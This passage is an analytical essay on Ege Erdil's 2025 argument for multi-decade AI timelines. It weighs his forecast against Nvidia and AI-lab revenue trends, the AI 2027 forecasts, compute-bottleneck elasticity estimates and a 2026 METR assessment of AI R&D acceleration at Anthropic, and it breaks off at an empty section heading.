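# Ege Erdil's 2025 case for multi-decade AI timelines

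## Erdil's forecast and the short timelines it opposed

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil argued that AI would probably need about 20 more years to become able to do all the work that people can do remotely. Many people in the AI field expected something close to this within a few years, and Erdil explained why he did not. He was then a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, which published the essay on 26 April 2025.

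An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give it as a median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level.

The choice of milestone can move that date by years. In a March 2025 Epoch podcast with Erdil, his colleague Matthew Barnett, who had shorter timelines, thought AI capable of driving economic growth of 30% a year was 10 to 15 years away. He thought the growth itself was 20 years away or slightly more, because he was only 70 to 80% sure that such AI would produce it. Erdil's essay concerns the full automation of remote work, which means AI can do every job task that a person can do from a computer at home. This excludes work such as plumbing and nursing, but the test is still strict, since an AI that handles nine tenths of an accountant's tasks does not meet it.

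A median also doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread. Erdil's median for full automation of remote work was 20 years away, and he gave it about a 30% chance of arriving within 10 years. Another forecaster with the same median could give the first decade 5%. The median also differs from the mode, the single most likely year. AI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed by many decades, and that long tail of late dates usually makes the median later than the mode. Newspapers confused the two when they reported on the best-known short forecast of 2025.

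### The forecasts of April 2025

That forecast was AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in the same month as Erdil's essay. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo founded the project after he broke with OpenAI in mid-2024. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, whom the RAND Corporation's forecasting initiative ranks first. Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the team had seen no good scenarios that tried to tell the whole story from start to finish, which theirs did with dates and numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario as going from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within 2027.

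According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so neither thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027. By AGI they meant an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several newspapers later compared the team's old mode (the single most likely year) with its newer medians, and so overstated how much its timelines had lengthened.

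Erdil placed himself between two other forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" in two to three years. The economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century. Erdil wrote that most people in the world would find a 20-year timeline aggressive, while most people in the AI field, and many at Epoch, would find it slow. He and Barnett had worked out in March that Erdil's timelines were about three times as long as Barnett's, which were about three times as long as Amodei's.

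### Erdil's posts and what they might do to his judgement

By the time the essay came out, Erdil had co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, with Tamay Besiroglu. Patel introduced them as its co-founders earlier that April in his podcast *AGI is still 30 years away*. Fortune reported that both would stay at Epoch "for another month or so", and that the launch led some users of X to question Epoch's integrity. One user took the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on frontier AI. By November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind, according to Patel's introduction in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

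Each of these jobs could bias a forecast, though not all in the same direction. Epoch depends on the credibility of its numbers, which gives its researchers a reason to be cautious about dramatic claims. A founder of Mechanize needs investors to believe that automating labour is feasible and enormously valuable, which favours shorter timelines. But the founder also needs the market to still be open in five years, not captured by the big AI companies by 2027, and a 20-year median fits that need. A halt to AI development would hurt Google DeepMind, so its employees have some reason to doubt that a halt is urgent.

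These interests probably explain little. Erdil gave a median of 40 years in 2023, before Mechanize existed, and his timelines have shortened since. The AI Futures Project also has a stake, since people listen to it largely because they fear that time is short.

### The three claims

Erdil based his 20-year timeline on three claims. First, revenue trends do not support short timelines, because even without a slowdown they put the full automation of remote work seven or eight years away, and he expected a slowdown. Second, there will be no software-only singularity, which is forecasters' term for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Third, AI workers will need vast computing power, at first at least as much as the brains of the people they replace.

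### How the dates moved

The essay caught Erdil partway through a series of revisions.

| Date | Milestone | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, written dialogue | AI can do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote | 40 years (about 2063) |
| Early 2025, LessWrong comment | Complete automation of jobs that people can do remotely | 30 years (about 2055) |
| March 2025, podcast with Barnett | AI can do any job that a person could in principle do remotely | "maybe 30 years" |
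| March 2025, same podcast | Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running | about 35 years (about 2060) |
| April 2025, podcast with Patel | AI can do "literally everything" in remote work | around 2045 |
| 26 April 2025, the essay | Full automation of remote work | about 20 years (about 2045) |
| November 2026, debate with Kokotajlo | "Full automation" | 2040 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 2023 question covered only jobs that were already fully remote, and allowed 1% of them to remain unautomated. In March 2025, Erdil recalled it more broadly, as covering any job that a person could in principle do remotely. The last row is even less precise, because Patel's summary doesn't define "full automation". If the term means remote work, Erdil's date moved about five years earlier in the 19 months after the essay. If it also includes physical work, his date for remote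 work alone is 2040 at the latest, and may have moved by more than five years.

In *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Erdil's median was 40 years, Kokotajlo's was 4, and that of Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was 13. By 6 April 2025, Erdil had cut his to 30 in a comment under the dialogue, mainly because he now expected AI companies' revenue to grow faster. In 2023 he had thought a leading AI company might take in $30 billion to $100 billion a year after a decade; by March 2025 he expected that in 2028 or 2029. AI had also progressed faster in mathematics than he had expected. He did not cut the figure by half or more, because the abilities he thought most jobs depend on, such as carrying a plan through a long and changing task, had improved only about as fast as he had expected.

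Erdil next cut his forecast from 30 years to 20, within weeks of the March podcast, and he does not explain why in the essay. A change of milestone hardly accounts for the cut, since "literally everything" in remote work is about as demanding as the test he used in March.

In that podcast, Barnett asked whether Erdil should "update all the way" at once if all his revisions went towards shorter timelines. Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they can, they should already have made it. Erdil answered that he had not revised often enough to see a bias, which was fair at the time. He has since moved his date earlier twice more, which strengthens the objection, but a handful of revisions all driven by the same few surprises is still weak evidence that his method is flawed.

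The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later before they moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August 2025, and to December 2030 by January 2026. In November 2025 he said that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the team had corrected errors in its model, and then to 2035. When the two graded their scenario in February 2026, they found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. For most of a year, the two camps' forecasts were moving toward each other.

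Both forecasters changed direction in the spring, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought their AGI medians about a year and a half closer, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. The main reason was that AI agents had improved at programming faster than the two had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

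The jump came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks, the milestone closest to Erdil's, before 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast was roughly the same as it had been in April 2025.

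Even that milestone does not quite match Erdil's. The AI Futures Project forecasts when such a system will exist. Erdil also defines his milestone by what AI can do, but he estimates its date from revenue and the total supply of computing power, which reach his thresholds only once AI is doing the work on a very large scale. Some of the gap between 2028 and 2045 is therefore the time needed to build enough data centres and deploy a finished system. That time cannot account for most of the gap, because the two sides disagree sharply about the next few years.

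That disagreement was the subject of the conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November 2026. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's 20% is a larger concession than the shift in his median, because in his April 2025 essay he had given a 30% chance to the full automation of remote work within ten years, and he was now describing something at least as dramatic within little more than two years.

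Erdil's view of near-term AI capabilities had also changed. In April 2025 he said that AI still seemed very far from being able to pick up an arbitrary game from the online store Steam and play it. Besiroglu said that he would substantially change his mind if AI could finish such a game, provided it was too new to have appeared in the training data. In November 2026 Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by the following year.

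### What a median of 5 or 20 years changes

One forum commenter doubted that the disagreement over median timelines mattered much. The commenter put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at 65 to 70%, against Erdil's 30%, but judged the two of them "not actually far off" because both estimates imply quite similar actions. The commenter thought a more important difference might be the chance of AGI within three years, which the commenter put at about 25 to 30% and guessed Erdil would put very low.

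Another participant replied that a median of 5 years and one of 20 do call for different plans. Politics has far more time over 20 years to affect whether anyone builds AGI. The longer median also favours what the participant called serial alignment agendas, meaning AI safety research in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra staff cannot speed it up much. Someone with a 20-year median could reasonably bet on a programme that needs 15 years, which would be a poor bet with a 5-year median.

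The reply is right about research of that kind, but it relies only on the median. By Erdil's April 2025 numbers, a 15-year programme had at least a 30% chance of finishing too late, so even someone who accepted his forecast had reason to fund quicker work alongside it. The number the commenter picked became central in November 2026, when Erdil and Kokotajlo spent little time on 2040 and argued about the years before 2029. Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed that 20% and 50% are not hugely different and that either would require a serious plan. They still disagreed about what to do next. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had just called for frontier AI development to be paused, or at least substantially slowed, and Erdil thought it was too early to pause.

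## The claim that revenue trends point to decades

Erdil objected to a common argument for short timelines, which held that AI had improved so much in five years that it must be close to doing all remote work. He said that people who argue this way are extrapolating a trend without saying which one. No benchmark measured the ability to automate remote work. They seemed to be thinking of how intelligent or impressive the systems were, but nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do an accountant's whole job. A more concrete measure can err the other way. Labour's share of the US economy had changed so little that extrapolating it would put full automation a century or more away.

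Erdil thought revenue was probably the most reliable trend. Companies pay for AI when it is useful to them, and revenue is measured in the same unit as the wages AI would replace, so a forecaster can at least estimate how much revenue would be enough. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the commentator Benjamin Todd later called revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game.

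Erdil used the revenue of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on. Nvidia is a public company, so it files accounts every quarter, and it sells to big technology companies as well as to AI developers. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Nvidia's sales measure the resources going into AI, not what AI produces. This complaint is fair, because Nvidia's revenue rises when customers buy chips, even if the demand they expect never arrives.

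### The $20 trillion threshold

Erdil then used the wages people now earn for remote work to estimate the revenue that would correspond to its full automation. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Multiplying the two gives about 28% of GDP, or $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so the global figure would be about $30 trillion, which Erdil cut to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of remote jobs.

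That last cut is a guess, but it makes little difference, because revenue that doubles every year takes only seven more months to grow from $20 trillion to $30 trillion. A much bigger assumption is that Nvidia's revenue has to equal the entire wage bill, which would mean that every dollar employers now pay remote workers would go to a chip company.

### Three ways to extend the line

Nvidia's revenue was about $39 billion in the quarter to January 2025, the latest it had reported when the essay came out. That is $157 billion a year, which would have to grow 127-fold, or double seven times, to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, that would take seven years, in line with Erdil's "7-8 year" figure.

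But Nvidia's recent growth had been closer to linear. Since early 2023 it had added about $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil thought was clearly too pessimistic.

He preferred a curve between the two. In straight-line growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles; on Erdil's curve it falls by only about 30%. Each doubling then takes about 1.43 times as long as the one before. By our calculation, which is not in the essay, if the first doubling takes a year then the seven together take

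1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 + 5.95 + 8.50 ≈ 26 years.

If the first takes nine months, the total is just under 20 years, which is about Erdil's median.

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% was not essential, since "anything pricing in some slowdown" would still yield multi-decade timelines. The same calculation shows that this is wrong. With a 10% fall per doubling, the seven doublings take just under 10 years, and with a 20% fall they take 15. The fall has to be about 25% before the total reaches two decades. Erdil therefore has to show that growth will slow a lot and fairly soon, not just that it will slow.

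His main evidence for a slowdown of that size was the dotcom boom. By his figures, internet companies' worldwide revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year, and has since grown to less than $10 trillion. He concluded that there had been "at most two" doublings since 2000 after inflation, but his figures are consistent with up to 2.7. Going from $800 billion to $10 trillion is 3.6 doublings, and inflation accounts for 0.9 of them, since US consumer prices rose by about 86% over the period. Two would be the maximum only if internet revenue today were no more than about $6 trillion.

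The error barely affects the comparison, because 2.7 doublings in 25 years is still roughly a tenth of the earlier pace. The bigger problem is that this is a single case, and it supports both sides. Internet revenue did stop doubling every year, but only after ten doublings, and Erdil's threshold for AI was only seven doublings away.

### How the same method gives four years

A LessWrong commenter extrapolated revenue to answer the same question and got 4.2 years. AI companies' revenue was then around $20 billion a year and tripling annually, and the commenter assumed that the companies would keep 10% of the value they create. Automating $20 trillion of work would then bring in $2 trillion, a hundred times the starting figure.

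The two extrapolations differ in both the revenue they follow and the threshold they set. Combining each series with each threshold shows which of these matters more:

| Revenue series, early 2025 | Years to $20 trillion | Years to $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, $157 billion, doubling yearly | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| AI companies, $20 billion, tripling yearly | 6.3 | 4.2 |

Using the AI companies' revenue instead of Nvidia's changes the projected date by less than a year. Lowering the threshold brings it forward by two to three years, and Nvidia's trend then gives an earlier date than the commenter's. The threshold matters more when growth slows, because the last doublings take the longest. On Erdil's slowing curve, Nvidia would take about six and a half years to reach $2 trillion and 26 years to reach $20 trillion. The case for decades therefore depends on the captured share at least as much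 as on the slowdown.

Nobody knows what that share will be. Competition should keep it well below 100%, since an employer has little reason to replace a worker with software that costs the same. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. But Erdil thinks AI workers will need vast computing power. If compute is scarce, customers will bid its price up towards the wages it saves, and its sellers will keep much more than a tenth. A share of 10% is also a guess, but it seems closer to how markets usually work than the 100% implicit in Erdil's threshold.

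The commenter thought revenue extrapolation was a poor way to forecast, and gave only about a 30% chance that growth would stay exponential or faster until revenue reached $2 trillion. They thought the exercise made timelines under four years plausible but not likely.

### Revenue up to December 2026

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, or $463 billion annualized. The table compares this with the values for that quarter on the three curves, which start from January 2025.

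| Curve | Time to $20 trillion | Revenue in the quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 7 years | $132 billion |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | 26 years | $113 billion |
| Adds $20 billion annualized each quarter | about 250 years | $74 billion |
| Actual | | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia's revenue clearly no longer follows the straight line. Its quarterly revenue rose by $19.6 billion in the latest quarter alone. That adds $78 billion to annualized revenue, nearly as much as the straight line adds in a year.

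The slowing curve is off by about 2%, but it implied that growth would be fading by now, with a rise of about 71% over the latest year. Growth instead sped up, from 73% in the year to January 2026 to 106% in the year to July, according to Nvidia, and 103% in the year to October. Erdil had cited Nvidia's falling growth rates as a sign of what was coming, and for now that fall has reversed. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be a rise of 91% on the year and would again be close to the slowing curve.

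Nvidia's accounts are now in some doubt. US securities regulators have begun an inquiry into the company's accounting practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage, its focus is unclear, and it may end without charges.

AI companies have grown faster than Nvidia. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The two companies' combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 7.5-fold.

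Some of that acceleration comes from the mix of the two companies. Epoch AI fitted trends to their revenue and found OpenAI's growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up. Todd therefore thought the key question was whether Anthropic could keep up its pace after overtaking OpenAI or would slow to OpenAI's.

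Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before, Nolan reported. OpenAI's grew nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. But OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

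Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept up with the commenter's projection of revenue tripling each year. The projection starts at $20 billion in April 2025 and reaches about $84 billion by the middle of the third quarter of 2026, when the two companies' annualized revenue was $108 billion. By the end of November, the projection reaches $115 billion. OpenAI's $50 billion and Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion total $118 billion, so the two would still have kept pace even if Anthropic had not grown in October and November. This comparison understates the industry's growth, because the commenter's $20 billion was for AI companies in general and the later figures cover only two of them.

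The revenue figures are also less precise than they look. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, as You and Bye point out. This makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate, and companies sometimes calculate theirs by scaling a single day's revenue up to a full year.

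### What under two years of data can show

Revenue data since April 2025 are enough to reject the straight line. They also show that no lasting slowdown had begun by October 2026, which counts somewhat against Erdil, who expected one by default. The data do not yet distinguish yearly doubling from his slowing curve. The two differ by $19 billion for the latest quarter, about as much as Nvidia's revenue grew that quarter. By January 2028, yearly doubling would give about $315 billion a quarter and the slowing curve $191 billion. The tripling line can be tested sooner, because it reaches $180 billion in April 2027. If OpenAI stays at $50 billion, Anthropic would need to be at $130 billion by then for their combined revenue to match it.

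Rapid revenue growth so far doesn't rule out a later stop. Internet revenue was doubling on schedule in 1992, 1995 and 1999. You and Bye describe how this could happen with AI. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, but only threefold in 2024. The growth of 2026 may be a similar spurt, which began when coding agents became good enough to pay for and will fade as the customers who want them sign up. Another spurt would depend on AI crossing another threshold of that kind, such as becoming good at white-collar work other than programming, and past revenue can't be used to predict whether it will.

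There is also reason to expect Nvidia's revenue growth in particular to slow. Its revenue of $463 billion a year is more than twice that of the whole generative AI industry, which You and Bye put at close to $200 billion in August. Some of Nvidia's chips do other work, such as ranking adverts, but much of the difference comes from companies spending in expectation of future sales. Nolan reported that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Nvidia's revenue can exceed its customers' AI revenue only as long as investors are willing to fund the gap.

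But forecasts of slower growth also have a poor recent record. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic was projecting revenue growth of fourfold or less for 2026, but Anthropic's run rate had grown about sevenfold by the end of July.

If Nvidia's revenue keeps doubling every year, it will reach $2 trillion around the end of 2028 and $20 trillion in the spring of 2032. Extrapolating the same trend in early 2025 gave similar dates, so the evidence since then has not moved the no-slowdown forecast later.

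### Jobs

Employment is a more direct measure of automation than revenue. The job losses to expect from a given level of AI revenue depend on what share of the value AI companies keep and whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

If AI companies take in nearly $200 billion a year and keep a tenth of the value they create, AI already produces about $2 trillion of value a year, equal to a tenth of the world's remote wages. If all that value came from replacing people, AI would already be doing about a tenth of the world's remote work. But if AI turns out to have replaced far fewer workers than that, either AI companies keep more than a tenth of the value, which would favour Erdil's higher threshold, or most of the value so far comes from helping people do more work. In the second case, revenue could pass $2 trillion while most remote workers still had their jobs.

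## The claim that AI research will not run away on software alone

Extending a revenue trend means assuming that AI will keep improving at roughly its present pace. Many forecasters with short timelines assume instead that AI will soon speed up its own development. Erdil considered this speedup essential to popular arguments that remote work will be fully automated in much less than ten years.

In these accounts, AI becomes better than people at programming and research well before it can do remote work in general. An AI company then uses it to improve AI software, such as the algorithms for training and running models. Better algorithms let the same chips run more and smarter copies of the AI, which find the next improvement sooner. No step has to wait for new chip factories, so the cycle could repeat within months.

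The loop does not have to accelerate, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more work. Suppose that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Progress then speeds up only if the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows down.

### Erdil's objections and his 10%

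Erdil thought forecasters underrate how hard it is to automate a researcher's job. Real research is messier than writing code and reasoning about results, so he expected AI to need about as long to master it as other remote work. The feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would then start too late to bring full automation much closer.

Automated researchers would also need compute and data to test their ideas. If a company multiplied its research effort many times over but kept the same chips, Erdil expected shortages of both to halt any acceleration.

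His remaining objection is to forecasters' usual assumption that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models. Erdil had worked on several projects to measure such gains, and thought that most of the important advances work only at large scale. If so, software progress could slow once the stock of chips stopped growing.

He called these arguments "not very strong". If they failed, he thought a software-only singularity was about as likely as not, and overall he gave it a chance of about 10%. To count, algorithmic progress would have to run ten times as fast for at least a few consecutive months within the next decade, while the stock of compute at most doubled.

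Those numbers imply only about a 20% chance that all three objections fail. He could be that confident even though he thought the arguments weak, because any one of them could be enough to stop the loop. If they were independent and equally strong, each would need only about a 40% chance of being right. Two of them concern compute, so they are not fully independent, and he must have had somewhat more faith in them than that.

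Erdil did expect explosive growth eventually, through the whole economy. Once AI does most kinds of work, the extra output can pay for more chips, data and research, and all three can grow together. This growth can begin only after AI has automated much of the economy, so it is no reason to expect that automation sooner. Until then, he did not expect "substantial acceleration of existing economic or algorithmic progress trends". This prediction is easier to test than his 10% figure.

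### Why AI companies might automate their own work first

One LessWrong commenter largely agreed that AI research is no easier to automate than other remote work, but still expected it to be automated first, because AI companies will try harder at it and have more data and expertise in their own field than in any other. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the companies were already trying very hard. He added that AI research suits current training methods because its results are fairly easy to verify and AI can improve them step by step.

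This reply weakens Erdil's first objection considerably. Two jobs can be equally hard to automate and still be automated years apart if one gets most of the effort. But some parts of AI research are easier to verify than others. A program can be checked by running its tests, while the value of a research direction may stay unclear for a year.

A different commenter thought that Erdil and AI 2027 disagreed mainly about whether the loop is possible at all. The commenter wrote that sceptics find few clear arguments that it is, so they lose interest and discuss the parts of the economy that build data centres, which does nothing to settle the question. Erdil would probably agree that this is the main disagreement. In November 2026 he told Patel that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how much they believed in the software-only singularity.

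### Whether faster researchers would help

In his essay, Erdil writes little about AI that is much faster and smarter than any person. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compared imaginary companies with the same total compute but different staff. Most people would expect a company with fewer researchers and less time to make much less progress. They argued that, by the same reasoning, a company with many fast automated researchers should make much more.

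Someone who believes compute is the bottleneck can answer that losing researchers would slow progress even though adding more would not speed it up. A LessWrong commenter asked why today's mix of labour and compute would happen to be so close to the point where extra labour stops helping.

It might not be a coincidence, because companies choose how much to spend on staff and on chips. If each is of little use without the other, a sensible company will buy them in roughly the proportion that leaves neither idle. The important question is then how quickly the benefit of extra researchers falls off beyond that proportion.

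### How far labour can replace compute

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the supply of compute limits what researchers can achieve, however many there are.

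Epoch AI had argued that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, but that other industries gave a clue. One study of US manufacturing had found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, which Epoch thought low enough for any software-only singularity to fizzle out. Tom Davidson responded to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In the discussion that followed, a commenter pointed out that if the elasticity is low, AI companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share has plainly not shrunk.

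Defenders of the bottleneck reply that the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Compute has grown enormously since 2012, but so have the models, and the number of such experiments has not kept pace with compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity both ways. They gathered figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how each company's mix of compute and labour changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

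They got an elasticity of 2.58 when the input was total research compute, meaning that labour can readily replace compute, but −0.10 when the input was near-frontier experiments. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The table shows how much research effort depends on these figures when a company starts by spending equally on the two inputs, then adds labour while keeping the other input fixed. Each entry is the resulting effort as a multiple of the original.

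| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 (total research compute) | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

At 0.7, even unlimited labour could not produce Erdil's tenfold speedup on fixed compute. At 1, a hundredfold increase in labour could.

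More research effort still has to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here F is the research effort that compute K and labour L produce together, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. Once AI can replace researchers, L grows roughly in step with A. If the elasticity is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. Erdil and his co-authors found in 2024 that this was possible, though the evidence was mixed. If the elasticity is below 1, explosive growth requires φ alone to be greater than 1. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible.

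The data are too poor to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the second estimate depends on changes in that number. They acknowledged that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

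Whitfill returned to the question in a July 2026 note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He and a colleague summarised a paper they had written with seven other economists, which covered several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and of compute for experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

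### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Four months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided direct evidence of a speedup. Over eleven weeks from August to October, a small METR team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on staffing, AI use, training compute and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

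The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR estimated roughly a doubling overall, and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

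Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

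That finding bears most directly on Erdil's case, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

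The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, mostly with clear answers. Erdil's first objection was that real research is not like this, so rising scores on such tasks do not refute him on this point. The share of the speedup that METR credits to AI is better evidence against him, because it concerns the work of Anthropic's researchers. Even people who took the loop seriously had expected less. Mowshowitz noted that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

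### What a doubling implies about labour and compute

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that doubled progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. AI improves through both better algorithms and more training compute, so if algorithms account for the acceleration, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. Cotra allowed for a two- to threefold increase. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experimental compute. If the two are equally important and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, the boost to labour is the square of the boost to algorithms, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guessed that the current boost to labour was about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

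Cotra thought this could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. But on the same assumptions, speeding up algorithmic progress tenfold with fixed compute would require a hundredfold boost to labour, and a larger one as ideas became harder to find. The extrapolation holds only if AI keeps providing boosts of that size, and the evidence covers only about a year of accelerated progress.

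Anthropic's experimental compute was probably not fixed either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. After allowing for this, Tadepalli put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If one simply divides the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate according to AI's share, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate using METR's figure for that share, and to less than 1.45 times using Tadepalli's.

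AI could also ease the shortage of compute by wasting less of it. If it chose experiments well enough to need only half as many, a company would in effect have twice as many chips for research. In their pessimistic estimate, Whitfill and Wu assume a fixed ability to predict from small experiments what will work in large models. If AI became steadily better at this than people are, a company could learn more from the same compute. Erdil's point about scale would still apply, though. No small experiment can reveal an advance that works only in a large model, so the gain would be limited.

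### Twofold against tenfold

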